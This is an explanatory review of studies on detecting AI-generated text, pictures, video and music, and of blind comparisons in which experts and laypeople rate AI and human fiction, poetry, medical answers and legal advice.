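Clues learned from one model can mislead people about the next. One of Russell and colleagues' five strong detectors, a copyeditor, caught between 87% and 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model at the time. The copyeditor had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid a list of known signs of AI writing, the copyeditor caught none of its articles. The other four detectors still caught at least 87%, so the group's majority vote was correct on every one of these articles. The five relied on different clues, which probably made the group harder to fool than its individual members. One noticed, for example, that most of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included someone called Emily or Sarah.

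Results of tests with newer generators vary widely by medium, and people did well on portraits. Kim and Kim showed participants an equal number of real portraits and ones that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 made in July 2025. Participants classified 85.2% of them correctly, with people in their 20s averaging about 88% and people in their 60s about 66%. People scrolling through a news feed would probably do worse, because the test showed one face at a time and half of the faces were real.

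AI video can be much harder to spot. In *DF26*, a test from September 2026, people called 25.2% of the clips from the hardest generator fake, but they also called 24.0% of the real clips fake. That gives a d′ of about 0.04, which is practically zero. The generator started from the first frames of the same real videos, so the fake and real clips were closely matched.

*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) found that listeners who heard one human song and one AI song did no better than chance when researchers paired the songs at random, but could tell them apart when the two were very similar. Random pairs differ in many ways unrelated to AI. Similar pairs have fewer of these differences, so clues such as synthetic-sounding vocals are easier to isolate. People listening to a playlist rarely have such a similar pair to compare.

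The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI content became harder to distinguish from real content after January 2025. It cites a study in which people mistook GPT-4o's text for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which they mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Neither figure alone shows how well people can tell the two apart, because that also depends on how often they correctly identify real people's writing and voices. It is also uncertain how well readers can detect prose from the latest models, since both Russell and colleagues and Milička and colleagues used models from 2024.

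AI models have also become better detectors. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on almost all of the portraits from the earlier study in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. The best models of June 2026 only matched adults in their 20s and 30s. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for people in their 20s. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also labeled 23% of the real photographs as AI. It was better than the young adults at telling the two apart (d′ of 3.4, compared with about 2.4), but its strong bias toward answering "AI" left its accuracy almost the same as theirs. People of every age showed little bias toward either answer.

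Detection of AI text has changed in a similar way. In early 2025, Russell and colleagues' freelancers were much better at it than GPT-4o, even when the model had a guidebook to their methods. By November 2026, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the leading general-purpose models were about as good as specialized detectors across 36,427 documents. These models can also explain their verdicts with quotations, which used to be a good reason to hire people. Human experts are now much less necessary when the only question is whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

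### Why a good detector can be a poor judge of quality

The clues that reveal whether a text came from a person or an AI often have little to do with its quality. An article isn't worse because it quotes someone called Emily, and a reader who notices the name hasn't checked whether the article is accurate. Someone can also miss every sign of AI in a medical answer and still see that the dose is wrong. A text may also have more than one source. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* treats who wrote the prose and who had the ideas as separate questions, because a person can have an AI write up an original argument. Recognizing the AI's phrasing wouldn't help a reader judge that argument.

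People can dislike AI art in principle and still enjoy it when they don't know the source. In the Astral Codex Ten quiz, 1,278 people said they utterly loathed AI art, even judged purely as art, but the two pictures they most often chose as their favourite were both by AI. These answers can be consistent, since the quiz used carefully selected AI pictures and they may have been thinking of the much worse ones they usually see. The artist who tested the quiz for the author disliked an AI picture of a ruined gateway because its ornaments followed no logic. For her, the flaw that revealed the source was also an artistic fault, so detecting AI work and judging its quality can overlap.

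People can misidentify who made a work when they use its quality as evidence. The experienced artists in Ha and colleagues' study sometimes blamed AI for human mistakes, and in the quiz a few people insisted that a 16th-century painting by Savoldo must be AI because the anatomy was so bad. They had drawn the wrong conclusion from a real weakness. The assumption that good work must be human becomes less reliable as AI improves. It might explain why the English instructors in Ramos's review identified only 28% of the machine translations, far fewer than they would have by guessing. The human translations came from students, so the instructors may have correctly judged the machine translations to be better and then assumed that a human wrote them.

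## Blind comparisons of fiction, poetry and pictures

To learn which works people prefer, researchers hide the source and ask people to choose between the works or rate them. In comparisons of literary prose, trained writers strongly preferred human passages to ones from ordinary chatbots, while general readers slightly preferred the chatbots' passages. When researchers trained a model on a particular author's books, both groups preferred the AI's passages.

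### Imitations of fifty authors

In 2023, experts still found AI fiction far worse than professional fiction. For *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) gave ten creative writing experts 48 stories, 12 by professional authors and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts judged each story on 14 yes-or-no tests that eight writers had helped to devise. The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while ChatGPT's passed 9% and Claude's, the best of the AI stories, passed 30%. The experts agreed only moderately on single tests (a kappa of 0.41), though their total scores correlated at 0.69. The human stories set a very high bar because they came from *The New Yorker*. No lay readers took part, so we can't tell from this study whether the public would have noticed the same gap.

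*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, describes a later experiment with both experts and laypeople. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The laypeople were 516 college-educated readers from the US and Britain.

The 28 writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers and models worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. Judges compared a human and an AI version of the same passage and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the version closer to it in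 style.

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the books into short passages. GPT-4o summarized each passage, and the researchers then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left out the passages that the writers had imitated, so the models couldn't have memorized them from this training.

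The results come as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The ratio here compares the odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human text. Since a judge must choose one or the other, the second odds are just the first turned upside down, and dividing by them squares the first. If p is the AI's win rate,

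odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

p = √(odds ratio) / [1 + √(odds ratio)]

An odds ratio of 1.87 corresponds to a win rate of 58%, because its square root is about 1.37 and 1.37 / 2.37 = 0.58. Mistaking 1.87 for ordinary odds would give 65%.

| Question | AI | Judges | Odds ratio | AI win rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Prompted | Writers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
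| Better written | Prompted | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | Writers | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Closer in style | Prompted | Writers | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Closer in style | Prompted | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Closer in style | Fine-tuned | Writers | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Closer in style | Fine-tuned | General readers | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

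When the AI was only prompted, general readers preferred its writing for quality more than half the time, while the writers did so less than half the time. Fine-tuning increased both groups' preference for the AI, and the writers' increased much more. General readers still favoured the AI by a wider margin, and the difference between the groups was too large to put down to chance.

The writers' verdict on the quality of fine-tuned prose is less certain than the other results. It is based on 270 judgments, and the confidence interval for the win rate is about 52% to 63%. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, one per author, and each was compared with three human ones, so a single unusually good or bad passage would have affected three comparisons. The writers' verdict on style is much more certain, with an interval of roughly 68% to 79%.

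*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports on the same experiment with 131 lay judges, so it is not an independent replication. It gives the writers' preference for human over prompted prose as 82.7%, but the table implies about 73%. The higher figure counts the majority vote of three writers on each pair, which exaggerates any preference. By this method, the gap between experts and laypeople after fine-tuning was no longer statistically significant for quality. The larger analysis, which seems more reliable, counted every reader's choice separately and found a difference.

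### What fine-tuning changed

The fine-tuned passages lacked many of the features that make AI prose recognizable. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. When the writers compared prompted passages with human ones, the odds that they would call a passage better written were about seven times lower if it had the highest Pangram score for AI than if it had the lowest. General readers did not penalize passages with high scores.

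This only partly explains the writers' choices, because a program that flags nearly all the AI passages and none of the human ones gives scores that mostly show whether a person or an AI wrote each passage. If writers prefer human passages for any reason, their choices will correlate with those scores.

Clichés offer a more specific explanation. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* estimates that the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the writers' choices. Adding two other features of style raised this to 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés fell to 1.3%, indistinguishable from zero. Clichés probably did put the writers off, but the estimate is correlational and about three quarters of the link remains unexplained. A cleaner test would be to have an editor remove only the clichés from the prompted passages, then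 show both versions to new judges.

The prompted and fine-tuned passages also aren't fully comparable, because the prompted ones came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones all came from GPT-4o and covered 30. With both groups of readers pooled, fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate on quality for 24 of the 30 authors, and the change ranged from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 46. Fine-tuning worked no better for authors with more published text to train on than for those with less.

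Still, the reversal rules out the simple explanation that expert readers respond to something only a human can write. A few hours of further training of the model could remove enough of what the writers disliked in prompted AI prose to change their preference.

### The reasons judges gave

Judges in both groups had to explain each choice in a few sentences. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, the lay judges most often praised passages that flowed well, were well organized or were easy to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful without saying why. The writers discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and rhythm, and more often quoted the lines that persuaded them.

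One pair of passages was about a character called Kant who posts a lot online. A writer preferred the version full of internet slang because it brought out the character's humour and self-deprecation. A lay judge had to reread that version and preferred the other for its simple language. Another lay judge asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so the complaint misses the point of his style, though the judge can't really be wrong about what they enjoyed.

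These explanations suggest that the groups apply different standards more than that laypeople notice less. The reader who complained about the long sentences, for example, had noticed them. But some remarks suggest that the groups also notice different things. Two writers independently marked down the same passage, an imitation of Annie Ernaux, for explaining class differences that the characters' behaviour had already made obvious. A reader who hadn't picked up on the behaviour would probably have found the explanation helpful.

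Experts and lay judges could also agree. In one comparison of passages imitating Marilynne Robinson, a writer and a lay judge both chose the fine-tuned model's version over the human one. The human version begins with a rambling thought about craving a berry, while the model's begins "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." The writer praised the rhythm of the repeated clauses in the model's version, and the lay judge found it very poetic.

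All these reasons may be unreliable, because people often don't know why they prefer something, and writers have more practice at producing an explanation. The writers' explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for the lay judges. The writers also earned more, at $75 for ten comparisons of quality, while the general readers in the larger analysis received about $15 an hour.

Trained writers can also favor prose that is easy to read. After learning that AI had written some of the passages they had chosen, one writer admitted to having been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having picked the easier passage over the more original one. Kahneman and Klein's work would predict this fluency effect mainly in people without the relevant skill, but short anonymous passages may bring it out in skilled readers too.

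### Writers' loss of confidence

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers gave hour-long interviews. Many were shaken. One felt "pretty horrified" at not recognizing the passages as AI. Another, who often edited school essays and thought they were good at spotting AI in them, found the fine-tuned passages frightening. A writer who had imitated Roxane Gay, an author they admired, began to doubt their own grasp of language. Others searched their own work for anything a model couldn't copy.

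Some of the writers interviewed had believed they could recognize AI prose and found they couldn't. One of them planned to start running students' work through AI checkers. Others doubted whether they could still recognize good writing, which is more serious for an expert judge. The experiment gives them less reason for this second doubt. A writer who preferred a passage for its rhythm and imagery hasn't made a mistake just because a model wrote it.

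The researchers' choice of reading for the interviews probably made the shock worse. They gave each writer 15 pairs of passages to read beforehand. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. The pairs came from both halves of the experiment, and in the first half the writers had chosen the human passage almost three times out of four. A writer who saw only these 15 pairs would think the human passages had done much worse than they did overall.

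Several writers responded that the value of writing lies somewhere other than in the finished text. One described writing as a way of seeing or thinking, and said that AI eliminates this. If a story's value lies in the human effort and experience behind it, a blind comparison can't measure that value, because it hides whether a person wrote the story. This position is coherent, but it no longer depends on human prose being better on the page.

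### Noise or varied taste?

The general readers' kappas are very low, between 0.08 and 0.26. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* treats the gap in agreement as a reason to recruit experts. But low agreement could mean either that the readers chose carelessly or that they chose carefully and liked different things.

Carelessness can't fully explain why these readers preferred the fine-tuned AI. They chose it 70% of the time, whereas people who click at random would choose it half the time. If some of them were clicking at random, the attentive ones must have chosen it more than 70% of the time. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

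Kappa adds to the win rate by measuring how much readers agreed about individual pairs, beyond what chance would produce. When 70% of choices go to the AI, as they did among the general readers, two readers will pick the same passage 58% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.12 raises that to about 63%. Among the writers, who split 58 to 42, chance agreement is 51%, and a kappa of 0.67 raises it to about 84%. The writers mostly agreed that the AI had clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others, so their 58% doesn't mean that each of them was nearly indifferent. The general readers leaned towards the AI overall but agreed little about which pairs were the exceptions.

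The general readers' limited agreement was real, and averaging across many readers makes their judgments more reliable. The formula used for Kaufman and colleagues' poetry ratings can estimate that reliability, if kappa stands in for the typical correlation between two judges. It gives about 0.74 for a panel of 21 general readers per pair and about 0.86 for three writers. The general readers' average is less consistent than that of the three writers but far from random, much like the average of the 106 students who rated poems.

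To separate noise from taste, researchers could show the same readers the same pairs again a month later. A reader who makes the same choices twice but disagrees with everyone else has unusual taste, while one who changes half of them was probably guessing. The distinction matters because averaging judgments reduces noise, but averaging different tastes may produce a preference that no reader holds.

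### Short passages, imitation and shared training

A 450-word passage tests voice and the quality of sentences, and may reward polish, but it can't show whether a writer can build a plot or end a novel well. One of the writers said in the interviews that with short pieces out of context, "your initial reaction often takes over". The experts in *Art or Artifice?* read stories of about 1,400 words and were far harsher on AI. The greater length may have exposed AI's weaknesses, but those stories also came from much weaker models and were compared with stories from *The New Yorker*, so the difference may have nothing to do with length.

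The task was also imitation, which favours a model trained on everything an author has published. Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompt. The writers could choose which authors to imitate and had no deadline, but they earned $75 a passage, and one said that limited time and the feeling of doing paid labour had affected the work. Readers who preferred the fine-tuned model's prose may partly have been responding to the style it learned from the imitated authors, who include a Nobel laureate.

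The human opponents were talented writers early in their careers, not the famous authors being imitated. The researchers kept the famous authors' own passages out of the quality contest because judges might have recognized them or found them online. The experiment therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can beat talented early-career writers at pastiche, but not that readers would prefer its writing to Han Kang's.

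The same 28 people wrote the human passages and judged them, though never their own. They had learned to write in similar programmes and may have favoured the habits those programmes teach. One of them compared AI's homogenizing voice to the homogenizing effect of American MFA programmes. Such a bias could well have inflated their preference for human prose over prompted AI, and it may explain some of their agreement. It is a poor explanation of the results after fine-tuning, when the AI won even though the bias would have worked against it.

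### Readers and texts in other studies

Experts outside the MFA programmes have also rejected prompted AI fiction. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) brings together five sets of ratings covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. It reports how often readers preferred the AI stories in four of the five sets.

| Readers | Human stories by | AI stories by | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
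| Business students | Average writers | BART-large, a small fine-tuned model | 57.59% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 12 models | 22.95% |
| Literary critics | Patricio Pron, a professional novelist | GPT-4 | 13.12% |
| Critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.16% |

The last row comes from the stories in *Art or Artifice?*. From top to bottom, the readers know more about literature and like AI fiction less, but the human writing it is compared with also gets stronger. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the texts, since business students might also have preferred stories from *The New Yorker* to AI fiction.

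Marco and colleagues tried to get around this by modelling what each reader cared about. They measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, and recorded which features the model relied on most. They then sorted the readers into two clusters by these features, without using data on who was an expert.

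Most lay readers fell into one cluster and most experts into the other, with the literature students split between them. The lay cluster gave more weight to readability, varied vocabulary and sentence structure. In the set of stories where they often preferred the AI, its prose had longer sentences and a richer vocabulary but was easier to read by a standard formula. The expert cluster gave more weight to the range of themes, sentence rhythm and shifts in feeling. The human stories that experts favoured tended to be less cheerful on average, with more emotional variation and less predictable links between sentences.

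This matches the reasons that judges gave in the imitation experiment, which makes it more believable. However, nearly all the readers of each story set were of the same kind, so the software's groupings may partly reflect differences between the story sets rather than between the readers. The fairest test would have experts and laypeople rate the same stories, as the imitation experiment did.

Laypeople's preference for AI is most striking in poetry. Marco and colleagues cite an experiment by Porter and Machery (2024), who asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to living writers, and kept the first ones it produced. In one part, 696 people rated five AI poems and five by the real poets on a 7-point scale. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and each scored higher than every human poem. Originality was the exception, with no clear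 difference. Porter and Machery think non-experts liked the AI poems because they express their themes more directly.

Only a third of the participants rated the poems without being told anything about their source, and most people in a companion test with the same poets said they rarely read poetry. The experiment had no expert readers for comparison, so it shows what inexperienced readers like but not whether poets would have disagreed. The ratings that students and poets gave short science-fiction poems in a study by Kaufman and colleagues give some reason to expect that they would.

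Lay readers have also preferred AI short stories in several comparisons. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports on a study by Sears and Weisberg in which 1,682 people rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Everyone was told who had written the story, sometimes falsely, so the readers weren't strictly blind. In *Bot or not*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, each person read one story, and half were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. This split makes the average rating a reasonable guide to the stories themselves, apart from the effect of the labels.

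Smaller or less formal tests had similar results. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, had 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, without telling them which was which. The AI stories scored slightly higher. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a blind public vote in which the AI stories did better on average than ones by established fantasy authors, including Robin Hobb. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* cites a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. These people chose to take the quiz, so the huge sample is less informative than it looks.

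Three stories are too few to show whether readers prefer AI fiction in general, because one weak story by Moravia would be enough to produce Farrell's result. A study with more readers would only measure more precisely how people feel about those three stories.

A study by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, *I, ChatGPT*, used many more stories and got a different result. The researchers collected 100 stories from students and had ChatGPT write another 100 from similar prompts. Then 380 people, who didn't know that AI was involved, each read one story. Readers found the AI and human stories equally entertaining and novel, but those who read AI stories felt less absorbed in the story's world. The researchers traced the difference to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns. Another group of researchers, writing in Down To Earth, describes experiments with over 2,000 people. Three of the experiments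 found human stories generally more absorbing than ChatGPT's.

Laypeople's preference for AI fiction is common but not universal, and it may depend on what they are asked. Sears and Weisberg's readers found AI stories better and more engaging, whereas Appel and colleagues' readers enjoyed AI and human stories equally but felt more drawn into the human ones. Asking readers only which of two passages is better written would miss such a difference.

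### Pictures

The large comparisons of artists and laypeople tested whether they could identify AI pictures, not which ones they preferred. The Astral Codex Ten quiz did ask for favourites, but its striking result concerned people who loathed AI art, not people with art training. It therefore doesn't show whether artists and laypeople like different pictures when neither group knows the source.

If the pattern in Hekkert and van Wieringen's older study of student art carries over to AI pictures, experts and laypeople should roughly agree about which pictures are inventive but disagree about which are well made.

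The prose experiment suggests that the answer would also depend on how good the AI pictures were. Artists' advantage at spotting AI pictures was much smaller in the quiz, which left out the clumsy ones. If artists' preferences depend on the same visible flaws that help them spot AI pictures, they would prefer human work to typical AI pictures but might have no preference, or even favour the AI pictures, if shown only the best ones. A fair test would show artists and laypeople the same pairs of human and AI pictures, some with typical AI pictures and some with selected ones, and ask only which picture is better.

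## Blind ratings of medical, legal and other professional work

The evidence is mixed on whether laypeople overrate AI answers that professionals would recognise as poor. Doctors and patients often agree about which source of medical answers is better overall, but disagree about narrower matters such as accuracy, empathy or harm. Patients aren't always the ones who favour the AI, even though, unlike readers judging a story, they often can't tell whether an answer is good.

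### The same answers before doctors and patients

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with a popular Chinese handbook on inflammatory bowel disease, a chronic illness that includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The handbook answers 263 common questions, and specialist doctors wrote most of it. In September 2023 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5. Three doctors and three patients then read each pair of answers without labels, chose the one they preferred and rated both from 1 to 5.

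The six raters chose ChatGPT's answer 48.4% of the time, nearly a tie. Doctors and patients both found ChatGPT more complete, but the doctors rated the handbook higher on accuracy, while the patients rated ChatGPT higher. This disagreement doesn't show in the average over all six raters, which was 4.12 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for the handbook.

The evidence is weaker for the doctors' preference than for the patients'. The doctors' result had a p-value of 0.02, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers dismiss a p-value of 0.03 because they ran so many comparisons. The patients' result had a p-value of about 0.001. Both tests treat the questions, not the raters, as the sample, so they suggest that these three patients would also favour ChatGPT on similar questions but provide little evidence about other patients. The doctors may also have recognized the handbook. The researchers chose only patients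 who had never read it, but the three doctors were authors of the study, and the book came partly from a hospital centre where some of the authors work.

Patients may have rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate because they were more complete. Someone who can't check a drug dose can still see that an answer is thorough, and may take that as a sign of knowledge. Ratings of completeness and accuracy correlated at 0.76 for ChatGPT's answers, but that figure combines doctors and patients, and thorough answers may really be more accurate.

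The handbook did best on 20 questions, mostly about psychological problems, where people with the illness had helped to write the answers. It clearly beat ChatGPT on those questions.

A later study of the same illness found closer agreement. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and three senior gastroenterologists answer 30 questions that patients often ask. Five other gastroenterologists rated the two almost equal for accuracy (4.50 for GPT-4o and 4.53 for the doctors) and found GPT-4o more complete. Ten patients, who rated how understandable and helpful the answers were, also scored the two about equally overall. On treatment questions, however, the patients rated the doctors' answers higher (4.54 to 4.21) and praised them in comments for being brief and focused, while the specialists saw almost no difference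 in accuracy.

In this study, completeness impressed the specialists more than the patients, but the evidence is thin because the patients' preference only just reached significance and the two groups rated different qualities. The averages also don't show that the specialists judged ChatGPT's advice on two topics, colonoscopies and foods to avoid, to be inappropriate. For example, it recommended yearly endoscopic checks while the disease is active, but the guidance that He and colleagues cite sets intervals of six to nine months for active Crohn's disease.

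### Empathy and trust in messages about cancer

Doctors and patients disagree most sharply about empathy, where patients preferred the doctors' answers. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 Chinese oncologists, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Some patients wanted an explanation of a symptom or a scan (education), while others wanted help choosing a treatment (decisions). Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients rated the answers in random order, without labels showing who wrote them. The table gives the share of answers they rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy.

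| Type of message | Raters | Oncologists' answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Education | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Decisions | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Decisions | Patients | 70% | 17% |

A model trained on the oncologists' ratings would learn to write more like GPT-4, while one trained on the patients' ratings would learn to write less like it, especially for decisions. The oncologists aren't obviously the experts here, because although they know more about chemotherapy, patients can better judge whether a message would comfort a patient.

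The study can't explain the reversal. Perhaps the oncologists gave credit for sympathetic phrases that their busy colleagues leave out, while the patients felt better understood by someone who dealt with the details of the case. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because it received only the patient's side of each conversation, and some patients already knew their doctor. Each patient rater also read more than 400 consultations without pay, so they may have relied largely on impressions.

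Patients also distrusted much of GPT-4's advice about treatment. They rated 93% of the oncologists' answers as at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of GPT-4's. Yet the panel's oncologists considered 96.9% of GPT-4's answers to these messages fully accurate, close to the 98.0% for their colleagues' answers, so laypeople can evidently distrust sound medical answers as well as trust bad ones.

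GPT-4 appears to have been less accurate than the oncologists on patient education, although Bai and colleagues conclude that it was less accurate only on decisions. In their counts, 180 of GPT-4's 2,364 education answers fell short of full accuracy, compared with 117 of the oncologists', a difference too large to put down to chance. On decisions, the figures were 59 and 38 out of 1,893, a borderline difference.

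### Potentially harmful answers

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) found that patients and specialists both preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of physicians. They took 100 questions from a German website where physicians answer the public, had GPT-4 answer them too, and showed both versions to 64 patients and 15 specialists. Patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and the physicians' answers 2.98. Specialists rated ChatGPT's answers 4.51 for correctness and the physicians' answers 3.55.

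Three specialists reviewed each answer. For 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers, at least one specialist flagged potential harm, often because the advice would lead to too much or too little treatment. The specialists rated these answers as less useful than the rest (3.93 against 4.59), but the patients rated them just as highly as the rest. Spotting the problem could take specialized knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

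Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming, but only one of the three specialists had flagged each of 15 of the 16 answers, so a patient who saw nothing wrong with one of these agreed with the other two specialists. The drop in the specialists' scores is also partly automatic, because the specialist who flagged an answer supplied a third of its score. Tests that use advice known to be wrong are better evidence of what patients miss. The specialists also flagged answers from the website's physicians more often than answers from ChatGPT.

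### Differences among doctors

Doctors also disagree with one another. The three physicians in Hannover agreed that their colleagues' answers were better than ChatGPT's, but not on how many of the chatbot's answers contained false information. The clinical pharmacologist, drawing on greater expertise than the two residents, found the most such answers. The pharmacologist also found false information in 17.1% of the physicians' answers, while the residents found it in 5.7% and 7.1%.

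ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians', but the evaluators still rated the quality of its information as poor. Two other researchers picked out the most serious errors. The physicians' were omissions, such as failing to mention a risk of bleeding from two drugs taken together, while ChatGPT had described Actrapid, which is insulin, as a painkiller. Krichevsky and colleagues considered the chatbot's mistakes much more serious, a difference that a simple count of errors would miss.

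De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025), in *When AI speaks like a specialist*, asked whether closer specialization makes doctors more critical. Six specialists in inflammatory bowel disease (IBD) and six other gastroenterologists rated answers by GPT-4 and by two human specialists. Overall, the IBD specialists gave higher marks than the other gastroenterologists (4.32 against 3.95), although the paper's discussion describes the IBD specialists as more critical. The twelve doctors together rated GPT-4 slightly above the human specialists. They picked out the AI answer only 33% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so they tended to mistake GPT-4 for the specialist.

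That preference for ChatGPT is hard to rely on because the paper's scores on individual criteria can't produce an overall lead for it. ChatGPT and the human specialists tie on three of the four criteria, and the specialists lead on the fourth.

### Legal advice and the public

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) studied whether laypeople would act on legal advice from an AI. They wrote 18 problems in traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions on a British online forum, and collected short answers from GPT-4o and three UK lawyers. Each participant read nine answers from GPT-4o and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

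Among 50 people who didn't know the sources, GPT-4o's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group of 78 gave averages of 7.08 and 6.82. These are modest differences. If they follow a bell curve, about 71% of the first group and 64% of the second gave the AI the higher average. (The difference mostly disappeared among people who knew who had written what.)

A further 110 people tried to tell the lawyers' answers from the AI's. Their average area under the curve (AUC) was 0.59, where guessing gives 0.50. AUC here is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen lawyer's answer as more lawyer-like than a randomly chosen AI one. The result corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, even lower than the 0.5 of the crowdworkers who looked at AI pictures. People had some idea of the source, but most of those who preferred the AI's advice probably couldn't have reliably identified it as AI-written.

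Readability doesn't seem to explain the preference. The AI's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but scored as harder to read on a standard formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have taken complexity as a sign of quality. Confidence may also matter. In one problem, someone's father had received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated the name and said that the section deals with obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket actually referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained what section 5 of that Act prohibits. A good lawyer should question the premise, but a layperson might take that as hesitation.

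Nobody checked whether the advice was accurate, so the experiments can't show whether people would have been wise to follow it. The lawyers were also unpaid and writing in an unusual format, since they rarely give a client a single paragraph of advice. The researchers shortened some of their answers by removing passages that restated the facts.

### The contracts professors

Legal experts can prefer AI answers too. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors supplied questions that first-year students might ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Some were about the facts of a case, and others were hypothetical, such as whether someone who promised $10,000 to the winner of a swim to Alcatraz can withdraw the offer when the swimmers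 are halfway there.

Each professor answered ten of the questions. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered them, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, none of them their own, and chose the answer they would rather give a student. Some comparisons were between the two AI systems. When the choice was between an AI answer and a professor's, the professors chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. All 16 chose the AI answer more often than not, and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%.

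The professors also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as poor enough to harm a student's learning. The share of each professor's own answers that were flagged ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the AI's rate was near the low end of that range.

The researchers tried to rule out length and style as the explanation. They told the models to aim for about 90 words, the average length of sample answers the professors had submitted earlier. They then measured seven features of each answer, including its length, organization, reading ease and confidence of tone, and used the differences between the two answers in a pair to predict which would win. Longer answers won more often, and easier-to-read answers won less often. But the AI beat the professors more often than these features predicted, and the gap was largest in the pairs where the AI's predicted chance of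 winning was lowest.

This makes it unlikely that the professors were simply rewarding length. It doesn't rule out the influence of style altogether, because the measures count words and sentence patterns. They would miss a well-chosen example or a graceful explanation, though it's debatable whether those are style or substance.

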